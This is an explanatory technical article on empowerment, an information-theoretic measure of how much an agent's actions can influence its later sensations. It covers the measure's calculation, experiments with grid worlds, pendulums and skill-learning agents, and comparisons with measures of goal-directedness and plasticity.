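# Empowerment: an information-theoretic measure of an agent's control over its future

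## Definition and calculation of empowerment

Empowerment is a measure, in bits, of how much an agent's actions could influence what it later senses. An agent here is anything that senses and acts, such as a bacterium, a robot or a game-playing program. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *Empowerment* (2005). They borrowed the mathematics from communication engineering, where it is typically used to calculate how much information a telephone line could carry, and treated the agent's actions as the message sent and its later sensations as the message received. The definition is goal-agnostic, meaning it refers to no goal, reward or task. Researchers have since trained agents to seek empowerment, built AI assistants that try to increase it in people, and used it to test language-model agents. Agents that seek empowerment often look purposeful, but whether it measures goal-directedness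 (the degree to which the pursuit of some goal explains a system's behaviour), the ability to reach goals, or something different from both depends largely on the details of the definition.

### A utility function for any body

To make an artificial agent behave well, a designer usually writes a utility function, a rule that scores situations so that the agent can prefer some to others. Each new task needs a new function. Animals face a similar difficulty, because natural selection corrects behaviour mainly through death, which gives sparse feedback. Klyubin and colleagues conjectured that some utility function is both local and universal, meaning that an individual could use it without long experience or knowledge of the whole world, and that it would apply to every species, whatever its body and surroundings.

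The examples used to motivate empowerment all concern an agent's options. Strategy in the board game Othello improved sharply once players discovered that, other things being equal, it is better to have more mobility, meaning more available moves. A bacterium with more sugar around it lives longer and so can reach more places. Money in a bank account lets its owner do more things. Sugar and money have no common unit, but each indicates how much its holder could do.

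Counting the available actions does not work, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. Whether two results are the same also depends on the point of view. Turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same result if only the page matters, but different results if the feeling in the hands matters too. Klyubin and colleagues therefore counted only the differences that the agent itself can sense. Influence that an agent cannot sense adds nothing to its empowerment, however much it matters to everyone else. For example, they wrote, a neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire. If you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, you will never know that you have this control, and it does not count towards your empowerment.

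### From actions to bits

Empowerment is defined using a loop with three parts at each time step $t$: the sensor reading $S_t$, the action $A_t$, and the state $R_t$ of the rest of the system, including the agent's surroundings. The sensor reading depends on $R_t$, the agent chooses $A_t$ based on that reading, and $R_t$ and $A_t$ together produce the next state, $R_{t+1}$. To find out what the actions could do, Klyubin and colleagues removed the link from sensor to action and imagined an agent with "free will". If the link remained, correlation would be mistaken for influence. For example, a commuter who opens an umbrella when the sky darkens would appear to influence the rain, because the action predicts rain without causing it.

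Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another. For a sent signal $X$ and a received signal $Y$,

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X).$$

Here $H(Y)$, the entropy of $Y$, is the uncertainty about the received signal beforehand, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is what remains of it for someone who knows what the sender sent. The result depends on how often the sender uses each signal. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the highest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input, $C=\max_{p(x)}I(X;Y)$. Empowerment over $n$ steps is the capacity of the channel from a sequence of $n$ actions to the sensor reading that follows it:

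$$\mathfrak{E}_n=\max_{p(a_t,\dots,a_{t+n-1})}I(A_t,\dots,A_{t+n-1};\,S_{t+n}).$$

The number of steps $n$ is the horizon. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2024) notes that the formula leaves out actions the agent cannot perceive and sensations it cannot act on.

Suppose an agent has four moves and each leads to a different place that it can recognise. The place identifies the move, so the agent's one-step empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In the corner of a walled grid, two of the four moves leave the agent where it was, so there are only three possible results and empowerment falls to $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) showed in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field, that in any deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach.

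Randomness in the results of an agent's actions lowers its empowerment. A switch that works 90% of the time, and otherwise does the opposite, gives the agent only $1-H(0.1)\approx 0.53$ bits. A switch that always does the opposite gives the full bit, because the agent can press the other way. A screen of random noise gives 0 bits whatever buttons the agent has. The picture is very hard to predict, so $H(S)$ is large, but knowing which button the agent pressed doesn't make it easier to predict, so the conditional entropy is equally large and the two terms cancel.

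Empowerment is defined using the maximum because assuming that the agent uses all its actions equally often, though easier, can understate its control when many actions have the same result. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. With equal use, the mutual information is under a tenth of a bit. The capacity is 1 bit, because the maximisation gives the last action half of the probability, making the two states equally likely. The gap can widen with the horizon. In the paper's three-state example, one state offers two distinct choices but also a way into a dead end that the agent cannot leave. Over five steps, most of the 32 action sequences finish in the dead end, so the equal-use calculation gives the equivalent of only 1.14 distinguishable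 outcomes, while the capacity still gives 2.

The standard way to find the maximum is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Blahut and Arimoto published separately in 1972. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. For each sequence, it then measures how much the distribution of results differs from the average distribution over all sequences. It multiplies the sequence's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with that difference, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Repeating these steps until the estimate of the maximum stops changing shifts probability towards sequences with distinctive results.

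In the grid corner, the algorithm starts by giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. Two of the moves fail, so the agent stays put half of the time. Each failing move therefore scores $\log_2(1/\tfrac12)=1$, and each working move scores $\log_2(1/\tfrac14)=2$. Multiplying the probabilities by $2^1$ for failing moves and $2^2$ for working moves, then rescaling them to sum to 1, gives 1/6 to each failing move and 1/3 to each working one. The three possible results are now equally likely, so the algorithm has reached the optimum after one round.

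The search generally takes more rounds, but *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that the problem is concave, so the search cannot get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one. The main obstacle is the number of action sequences. Five actions over ten steps make almost ten million sequences, and in the version by Jung and colleagues, the work per round grows with the square of that number.

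### The evolution experiments

Klyubin and colleagues first used the measure to design bodies. They put a simulated agent on an infinite square grid with a signal source at the centre. The signal weakened with the square of the distance. The agent could stay where it was or step to one of the four adjacent cells. Its sensor had up to 20 sampling points at fixed positions around it, inside a square of 21 by 21 cells. The reading was which point had the strongest signal, so a sensor with 20 points had 20 possible readings. An evolutionary algorithm added and deleted points at random, scored each layout by the agent's 4-step empowerment minus a tiny penalty per point, and kept the five best layouts in each generation.

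The best sensor at the source gave 4.322 bits, and the best at the more distant position (20,20) gave 2.807. Raising 2 to these powers gives the equivalent number of distinguishable readings an agent can choose among, which is 20 at the source, all that its sensor has, and 7 at (20,20). Some values in between do not correspond to whole numbers of readings. The 3.248 bits at (20,0) correspond to 9.5, presumably because the sensor breaks ties between points at random, so some readings only partly reveal where the agent went.

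At the source, the sensor limits empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv calculated in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper from the same year, that an agent on an open grid can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells in $n$ steps. In four steps it can reach 41 cells, or 5.36 bits, which is more than a sensor with 20 possible readings can distinguish. Capdepuy's doctoral thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010), later proved the general rule that an agent's empowerment cannot exceed either the capacity from its actions to the world or the capacity from the world to its sensor. Far from the source, empowerment is limited instead by how little four steps change the direction of the source.

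The layouts also changed with location. Near the source, the sampling points formed a blob, which registered the agent's displacement from the source, and further out they formed an arc, which registered only its bearing. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) repeated the experiment at each cell along a line going east and found that the layout switched from a blob to an arc between 11 and 12 cells from the source. Arcs already existed in the evolving population closer to the source, but they had lower empowerment there than blobs.

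The matching experiment held the sensor fixed, at 16 readings that gave a coarse bearing, and evolved the actions instead. An agent could have up to ten actions, each a jump of at most four cells horizontally and four vertically. At the source and at (10,10), the best action sets reached 4.000 bits, equivalent to all 16 readings, and four different actions were enough. At (20,20), the value was again 2.807 bits, equivalent to seven readings, and the evolved sets had only two or three actions. When Klyubin and colleagues allowed longer jumps, the value reached the full 4 bits at every starting place they tried. The best action sets varied far more from run to run than the best sensors had.

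The experiments show that empowerment is practical to calculate in a small world, and that selecting for it produces sensible designs without a built-in notion of "bearing" or "distance". They do not support the broader conjecture that natural evolution favours empowerment, because the algorithm selected for empowerment directly.

### Choices that change the answer

The formula is universal, but anyone who uses it has to make several choices, and different choices can reverse which of two situations has higher empowerment.

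Empowerment depends most obviously on the horizon, the number of steps over which it is calculated. In a maze of 10 by 10 cells, Klyubin and colleagues found one-step values between 1 and 2.32 bits, which depend only on the walls next to the agent. At ten steps the values ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, where the top value means that the agent can reach 85 of the 100 cells. Cells with high values had short average distances to the rest of the maze. With 100 steps the agent can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores $\log_2 100$ bits and the measure no longer distinguishes between them. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because all places are alike to an all-powerful agent.

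*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) objects that any choice of horizon is arbitrary and ignores how much the agent discounts the future. It adds that such a measure can miss control over what happens along the way. This seems right for the $n$-step version, which uses only the final sensor reading. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) address the first objection by measuring the state at a random time, with later times less likely. A discount factor sets the timescale. This factor still has to be chosen, but its effect is gradual, whereas a fixed horizon imposes a sharp cut-off.

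The choice of sensor can matter just as much. In the companion paper's other example, an agent on an open grid has a 5-step empowerment of $\log_2 61$, or 5.93 bits, everywhere. Klyubin and colleagues then added a box that the agent could push. If the agent senses only its own position, its empowerment stays the same. If it also senses the box's position, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because paths that end in the same cell can leave the box in different places. The agent affects the world in the same way in both cases. If the box cannot move, sensing it makes no difference, and empowerment is slightly lower near the box because it blocks the agent's movement.

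Empowerment also depends on whether the agent knows its context, meaning information about the state of the world that it has before it acts. Capdepuy's simplest case is a gate whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, like a staircase lamp with two switches. The agent sets one input and the world sets the other at random. The agent's empowerment is 1 bit if it knows the other input and 0 bits if it doesn't, because the output then carries no information about its action. In another example, an agent lives on a line of three cells and can move left, move right or stay. If it knows its position, its empowerment is 1.58 bits in the middle and 1 bit at either end. If it is equally likely to be at either end and cannot tell which, its empowerment is only 0.58 bits. On average, knowing more of the context never lowers empowerment and often raises it.

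The last choice is whether the agent gets feedback while it acts. The original definition is open-loop, meaning the agent fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without observing the results. Suppose the 90% switch controls a lamp whose starting state the agent cannot see, and the agent has two turns, in either of which it may leave the switch alone. Its empowerment without feedback is 0.53 bits. If it can look at the lamp after the first turn and press again only when the first press failed, it gets the state it wants 99% of the time, and the choice between "on" and "off" provides 0.92 bits.

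Feedback also breaks the ordinary formula. Imagine an agent that watches the random screen and presses whichever button matches the last picture. Its actions and the pictures share plenty of mutual information, yet all the influence runs from the screen to the agent. Capdepuy therefore replaced mutual information with directed information, which James Massey had defined in 1990 for sequences with feedback, and which counts only influence running forward from one sequence to the other:

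$$I(A^n\to S^n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}I(A_1,\dots,A_i;\,S_i\mid S_1,\dots,S_{i-1}).$$

Each term measures how much information the actions up to that point provide about one sensor reading, beyond what the earlier readings already provide. For the button-presser, every term is zero. Without feedback, the sum equals the ordinary mutual information. Empowerment with feedback is the largest directed information over all the ways the agent can act, including those that respond to what it senses. Most studies have used the open-loop version, which is far easier to compute. Salge and colleagues hypothesized that the difference would be small in most settings.

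### Potential and effective empowerment

All these versions take a maximum over action probabilities, and the probabilities that achieve it need not resemble the agent's actual behavior. The 2005 paper states this directly: "Empowerment quantifies what the agent can potentially do, not what it actually does." In 2008 Klyubin and colleagues described the calculation as removing the agent's controller and studying its body, the "empty shell" that remains.

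*Effective empowerment* is the mutual information between an agent's actions and future states under the policy the agent actually follows. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks actions from what it observes. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses the term in this sense, partly because an observer can sample what people do but not everything they might have done. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the same idea "on-policy empowerment" and notes that it can never exceed the maximum, $I^{\pi}(A;S'\mid s)\le\mathfrak{E}(s)$, where $\pi$ is the policy, $s$ the current state and $S'$ the next.

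Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference between empowerment and effective empowerment with a hiker. A hiker who climbs to a peak and stays there, with many trails leading down, has high empowerment. Effective empowerment measures the hiker's setting off down one trail or another. Similarly, an agent in a room with four doors, each leading somewhere different, has 2 bits of empowerment. Its effective empowerment is 0 bits if it always takes the north door and 2 bits if it picks a door by rolling a fair four-sided die.

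## Empowerment as a reward for learning agents

A designer can motivate an agent with empowerment by making it prefer states where its empowerment is high. In the simplest version, the agent predicts the state that would follow each available action, calculates the empowerment of each state, and takes the action that leads to the highest value. The designer can also use empowerment as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. The agent may then pass through states with low empowerment to reach better ones. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) points out that an agent can also raise its empowerment without going elsewhere, by changing its surroundings or itself.

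An agent that seeks empowerment considers many actions that it never takes. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, call these "probing" actions, and the agent uses them only to calculate a state's empowerment. The probabilities that achieve channel capacity apply to these probing actions. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, showed that in a deterministic world these probabilities make every reachable final state equally likely. An agent that followed them from the middle of an empty room would be equally likely to end up in any cell within its horizon, whereas an agent that seeks empowerment walks to the middle and stays there.

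### Calculating empowerment at scale

The agent has to calculate empowerment for every state it might enter next, and with $|A|$ actions and $n$ steps, each calculation covers $|A|^n$ action sequences. There can also be far too many states for the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to go through, since even a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has $2^{400}$ possible states.

Physical systems have continuous states, which can't all be listed, so Jung and colleagues used random samples. They described the result of each action sequence by a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, drew 200 samples from it, and ran the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on the samples. Their simulations were deterministic, so they added noise. Without it, different actions would almost always lead to at least slightly different states, and nearly every state would get the maximum score. The amount of noise therefore determines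 which differences count. They chose this amount and the horizon by trial and error.

Their best-known test was a pendulum, a one-metre pole with a motor at one end. The pole starts hanging down. The motor can apply at most 5 newton-metres, about half of what it takes to hold the pole horizontally, so it has to swing the pole back and forth to build up speed. At each step, the agent chose whichever of five torques led to the state with the highest 3-step empowerment, which meant comparing 125 sequences for each possible next state. Without being told to, it swung the pole up and balanced it for the rest of the 20-second run. Its path was close to that of a controller optimised for this task.

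In a second version, the agent had to learn the physics. It settled into steady behaviour after 3 episodes of 500 steps, while RMAX, a standard learning algorithm that was given the task, needed between 23 and 165 episodes. The comparison somewhat favours empowerment, because RMAX also had to discover where the reward was and used a grid that had to be explored cell by cell, whereas the empowerment agent's model could generalise from a few samples. RMAX performed better in the end.

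Jung and colleagues attribute the success to the kind of task. In pole balancing and bicycle riding, the agent's task is to stay "alive". Once the bicycle has fallen over, no action makes any difference, so empowerment is zero. Seeking empowerment would have failed if the task had been to hold the pole at a slant. In a maze with an arbitrary goal, it would at best lead the agent somewhere central.

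### A learned lower bound

The sampling method still has to list every action sequence. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, avoided the list by assuming that both actions and results follow Gaussian distributions, and again found the highest empowerment with the pendulum upright. Mohamed and Rezende's solution was more general. They began by turning the mutual information around, so that it measures how much the final state $S'$ reveals about the action sequence $A$ that led there from the starting state $s$:

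$$I(A;S'\mid s)=H(A\mid s)-H(A\mid S',s).$$

The first term depends only on how the probing picks its actions. The second equals $-\mathbb{E}[\log p(A\mid s,S')]$, where $p(a\mid s,s')$ is the true probability that sequence $a$ was the one that led from $s$ to $s'$. In a complex world, nobody knows this probability. Mohamed and Rezende replaced it with an estimate $q(a\mid s,s')$ from a neural network called the decoder, which looks at the starting and final states and guesses what the agent did in between. The error this introduces is

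$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(A\mid s,S')]-\mathbb{E}[\log q(A\mid s,S')]=\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\big]\ge 0.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the guess is from the truth and is never negative. Using the guess can therefore only lower the result, which gives the bound

$$I(A;S'\mid s)\ \ge\ H(A\mid s)+\mathbb{E}[\log q(A\mid s,S')].$$

The two sides are equal when the decoder is perfect. In the earlier example of the agent in the grid corner, two of the four moves fail. If the agent uses all four equally often, $H(A\mid s)$ is 2 bits. A perfect decoder identifies the working moves, but gives each failing move a probability of 1/2 when the agent stays put. This leaves 1 bit of uncertainty half of the time, so the bound is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits. A decoder that always gave every move a probability of 1/4 would lower the bound to 0.

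Training alternates between updating the decoder, which learns from records of what the agent did and where it ended up, and shifting the probing towards action sequences that the decoder can recognise. Another network learns to estimate the empowerment of any state directly. The method needs only samples of what happens, not a model of the world, and the computation it requires grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially.

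In a two-room environment small enough for exact calculation (at most 400 states), the estimates from 20-by-20-pixel images had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values. In larger environments, the agent walled itself off from flowing lava and kept away from a predator. The method's weak point is the decoder, because if it has had little training in some part of the environment, the bound there is low and the agent may avoid a state that offers it plenty of control.

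### From action sequences to skills

Later researchers replaced the fixed action sequence with a skill, a complete policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ selected by a hidden variable $z$, so that the agent can respond to the states it reaches. The agent draws $z$ at random and follows the corresponding policy, and a classifier $q(z\mid s)$ predicts $z$ from the resulting states. The agent's reward is $\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)$, which is high when the states make the skill easy to identify. The average reward is the same bound with $Z$ in place of $A$. With eight equally likely skills, it can reach 3 bits.

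Two early methods differed mainly in which states they gave the classifier. *Variational Intrinsic Control*, by Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, used the states where a skill started and ended. *Diversity Is All You Need* (DIAYN) used the states along the way, so each skill had to be recognisable throughout.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) proved in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that skills learned by maximising mutual information are not optimal for every possible reward, contrary to the hope that a large enough set of skills would contain a good policy for any later task. For example, suppose that one policy takes the agent to the left room 90% of the time, another takes it to the right room 90% of the time, and both otherwise leave it in the hallway. A third policy leaves it in the hallway 20% of the time and takes it to each room 40% of the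 time. Using the first two equally often gives 0.9 bits of mutual information, the most that any mixture of the three can achieve. Training drops the third policy because its results are much like a blend of the other two, so using it would lower the mutual information. Yet the third policy is the best of the three if the reward is in the hallway.

The training does yield a good starting point for adapting to a new task. Eysenbach and colleagues also proved that, for a certain way of adapting, the learned distribution over skills minimises the worst-case regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible result when an adversary picks the reward.

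Learning skills also differs from seeking empowerment. Skill training usually starts from one state and improves what the agent can do from there, while seeking empowerment requires finding the states from which the agent can do the most. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. In each training episode, one policy moves the agent to a new state, and a randomly drawn skill takes over from there. The first policy's reward is a lower bound on that state's empowerment, based on how well a classifier can distinguish the skills when they start there.

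They tested the method in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft with 22 achievements. After a billion steps without any reward from the game, the agent reached 7 or 8 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method without game reward. It gathered materials, made tools and fought off zombies, and early in training it built shelters out of plants and crafting tables. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but didn't learn the more complex crafting.

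These results still depended on a human choice of which variables the agent should control. Ji and colleagues measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory, because control over health or hunger would include skills for making itself ill. In another test, they put a simulated four-legged "ant" in an arena with a ball. When empowerment covered the ant's whole body and the ball, the ant went to the centre of the arena. When it covered only the ball's position, the ant went to the ball, and its skills kicked the ball in different directions. The reward function contained no goal in either case, but the choice of variables influenced the ant's behaviour much as a goal would.

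### Wind and other agents

Skills can respond to what happens, but most earlier agents calculated their empowerment over fixed action sequences. Tiomkin and colleagues showed how this can mislead an agent, using a grid where a bridge three cells long, with deadly water on both sides, led from a narrow corridor to a large open space. In 30% of steps, wind pushed the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Most fixed sequences meant to cross the bridge end in the water, so ordinary empowerment falls towards the middle of the bridge, and an agent that always moves towards higher empowerment never crosses. An agent that can correct its course is much more likely to get across.

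Their alternative, process empowerment, lets the probing respond to each observation. For actions $A_0,\dots,A_T$, it is the maximum of

$$I(S_{T+1};\,S_1,\dots,S_T,A_0,\dots,A_T\mid s_0)$$

over all policies that use feedback. In the bridge world, this quantity rises steadily from the corridor to the open space. In a deterministic world, it equals ordinary empowerment.

Two further experiments tested empowerment as an aid to safe navigation. In a hallway, a simple controller always steered right and got stuck in a horseshoe-shaped obstacle a third of the time. When the agent sometimes took the empowerment-seeking action instead, it got around the obstacle. With noise in 20% of steps, this worked only with process empowerment. On a racetrack, where the controller occasionally drove the agent off the edge, process empowerment still helped with 25% noise, while ordinary empowerment almost completely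 failed.

Process empowerment has a flaw, which Tiomkin and colleagues partly acknowledge. It counts the agent's intermediate observations as well as its actions. If a coin lands at random after the first step and then lies still, the agent's first observation of the coin predicts its last, so process empowerment is 1 bit even though the agent can't affect the coin. Leaving out the intermediate observations would fix this, but Tiomkin and colleagues have no equally convenient algorithm for that version.

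Other agents are another source of disturbance. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats a group as a set of overlapping communication channels. Each agent's own actions are the signal sent to its future state, and other agents' actions are noise that reduces its empowerment. The method approximates the group's motion by linear equations with Gaussian noise so that the channel capacity can be calculated. It still uses action sequences fixed in advance, although Tiomkin and colleagues expect feedback to be especially important when agents react to each other.

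### Do people seek empowerment?

Some evidence suggests that people do something similar. In a 2023 study by Brändle and colleagues, adults played an alchemy game in which they combined elements to make new ones. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* reports that the players tried to create elements that made more reactions possible. It also cites work by Melnikoff and colleagues that linked empowerment to "flow", the feeling of effortless mastery.

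The alchemy result fits the theory but does not show that people value options for their own sake, because a player who wants to discover as many elements as possible also has good reason to prefer ones that react with many others. Counting reactions is much simpler than calculating a channel capacity, so the study is stronger evidence for a preference for options than for the exact formula.

### Options that the agent never uses

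An agent that only seeks empowerment has no reason to use it. In the room with four doors, any door may lead to a room with fewer exits, so the agent stays where it is. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* notes that such an agent may remain in a small area from which it could reach many states. The method of Ji and colleagues makes the agent use its empowerment, but it picks the skill at random, so the skill serves no particular purpose.

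Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, supplied a purpose by adding a task. They maximise mutual information only over action distributions that promise enough reward:

$$\max_{p(a\mid s)} I(A;S'\mid s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[Q(s,A)]\ge \bar Q_s.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it carries out sequence $a$ and then acts optimally, and $\bar Q_s$ is the required minimum. In practice, the task is given a weight $\mu$. At $\mu=0$ the agent seeks only empowerment, and at high values it follows the best policy for the task. On a 9-by-9 grid, average 2-step empowerment within the constraint fell from 1.93 bits to nearly 0 as $\mu$ rose, because few action sequences were good enough for the task.

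The conflict between reaching a goal and keeping options open was clearest when the shortest route to the goal led through a tunnel, where the agent could only move forwards or back. With a weight of 0.03 on the task reward, the agent stopped at the entrance. At 0.04 it stopped one cell inside, and at 0.17 it went through and reached the goal. A task reward therefore gets the agent to the goal only if it is large enough relative to the value placed on keeping options open.

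Keeping options open might still help if the goal can change. To test this, Catenacci Volpi and Polani ran 10,000 simulations in which the goal moved to a random place after 5 to 8 steps. An agent that had taken a longer route around the tunnel did no worse than one that had taken the shortest route, and perhaps slightly better. But they counted rewards only from the moment the goal moved, so the comparison leaves out whatever the agent had already lost by taking the detour.

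## Empowerment compared with goal-directedness

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has, not whether the agent seeks control or uses it for a purpose. Someone who inherits money has more options, whatever they do with it. Someone who saves every month is seeking options, and someone who spends their savings on a house is giving up options for a purpose. In this example, empowerment depends only on how much money each person has, so telling the three people apart requires looking at what they do.

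### A measure of purpose

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Based on this idea, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues proposed maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it acts at random.

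The calculation starts with a utility function $U$ that the agent might be pursuing. Agents can pursue the same thing with different amounts of skill, so the next step is to consider every average utility that some policy could achieve. For each of these levels, one finds the most random policy that still achieves it. This policy serves as the prediction for an agent with that much skill, and it assumes nothing else about the agent. For a single decision $d$ in situation $s$, the predictions all have the form

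$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s])}{\sum_{d'}\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s])}.$$

The number $\beta$ represents skill. At $\beta=0$ the prediction is a random choice, and as $\beta$ grows it moves towards always choosing the best action. The last step is to find the $\beta$ that best predicts the agent's actual policy $\pi$, and to compare that prediction with a random guess among the $|D|$ available actions:

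$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log_2\pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\log_2\tfrac{1}{|D|}\right].$$

For a series of decisions, one adds up the differences. Doubling all the utilities does not change the result, because halving $\beta$ gives the same prediction.

### Three mice

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes left or right. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

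Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is $0.8\log_2 0.8+0.2\log_2 0.2=-0.72$. Giving each direction a probability of 0.5 yields −1, so the mouse's MEG is 0.28 bits. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.19.) A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 1 bit, and one that picks a direction at random has a MEG of 0.

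All three mice have 1 bit of empowerment over getting the cheese, because wherever the cheese is, one move gets it and the other doesn't.

| Probability of going to the cheese | MEG (bits) | Empowerment (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Effective empowerment, which counts only the variation in what an agent actually does, is highest for the mouse with no purpose. The reliable mouse scores 0, because anyone who knows where the cheese is also knows what it will do. Any policy that is deterministic in each state scores 0 too, however purposeful it is, including a chess program that always plays the same strong move in the same position. MEG and effective empowerment add up to 1 bit for these mice, but not in general. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 on both.

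MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system cannot be goal-directed towards anything it cannot affect. If no action changes the average utility, every policy achieves the same average utility. The most random of these policies picks actions at random, so it predicts the system's actions no better than a guess. Control over an outcome is therefore necessary for goal-directedness towards it, but not sufficient, since the random mouse has control without being goal-directed.

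This holds only if the calculation of control includes the context, which here is the location of the cheese. Someone who ignores it will find that going left and going right each get the cheese half of the time, so they would calculate an empowerment of 0 bits for all three mice, including the one that never misses. MEG can use any outcome that the agent's action affects, even one that the agent never senses. A woman who leaves money to a charity in her will is pursuing a result that she will never see, and that result adds nothing to her empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it.

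The two measures also respond differently to task difficulty. In an experiment on a windy grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to three. The optimal policy's MEG with respect to the reward fell by more than half. More policies do well on an easy task by chance, so success is weaker evidence of a purpose. The agent's empowerment over its position would not have changed, because the grid, the wind and the available moves were the same.

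A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also has a MEG of 1 bit, because $\beta$ can be negative. This may seem odd, but MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such cases a minus sign.

In this scheme, an agent that seeks control is goal-directed, with empowerment as its utility function. The agent that swung up a pendulum to increase its 3-step empowerment would have a high MEG with respect to empowerment. It would also have a high MEG with respect to keeping the pole upright, because an agent pursuing either goal would make nearly the same movements. Behaviour in one setting may therefore not show whether an agent values control or something else that requires control in that setting.

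Goal-directedness and having more options tend to go together. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish policies that were optimal for some reward from policies picked at random, in small deterministic worlds with ten states. The most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state, followed by how many exits its states had. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed stayed in the same state less often and had more exits available.

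### Plasticity and agency

Even if empowerment doesn't measure purpose, it may be part of what makes something an agent. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, start from the idea that an agent both influences what it observes and responds to it. They call the second capacity plasticity, and measure it as the directed information from observations to actions:

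$$\mathfrak{P}=I(O_{1:n}\to A_{1:n}).$$

A machine that follows a fixed sequence of actions has zero plasticity. So does any agent in a single deterministic environment, because its observations contain no new information. To measure how much an agent could respond, one can instead take the maximum plasticity over a set of possible environments.

The agent sends actions and receives observations, while the environment does the reverse, so they can swap roles in the mathematics. Each one's empowerment is therefore the other's plasticity. If Alice and Bob play poker, each is the other's environment, and Alice's influence on Bob is the same quantity as Bob's responsiveness to Alice.

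Abel and colleagues derive a trade-off from this. Over the same period, the influence in the two directions adds up to the mutual information between all the actions and all the observations, which can't exceed the entropy of either. With two actions and two possible observations, the total is at most 1 bit per step. They illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room, the light goes on and off at random and the lever does nothing. In the last, the lever controls the light completely. The mouse can learn the most from the light in the first room and has the most control over it in the last.

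The trade-off applies to effective empowerment because it concerns the information that flows under one particular policy. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) found an extreme case in a world with two states and two actions. The policy with the highest plasticity used a different fixed action in each state, and had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no effective empowerment. The policy with the highest effective empowerment chose actions at random in both states. In a larger world, an agent that maximised plasticity crossed a bridge into a room where every action led to a random place. An agent that seeks empowerment would avoid that room.

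Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and its empowerment are both above zero. Suppose a thermostat registers only "cold" or "warm", and turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. With the heater on, the next reading is "warm" 90% of the time, and with the heater off, it is "cold" 90% of the time. The thermostat's one-step empowerment is then 0.53 bits, the same as the 90% switch's. Its plasticity is 0.47 bits per step, which is the uncertainty that remains about each reading when the heater's previous state is known. Both numbers are positive, so the thermostat is an agent by this criterion.

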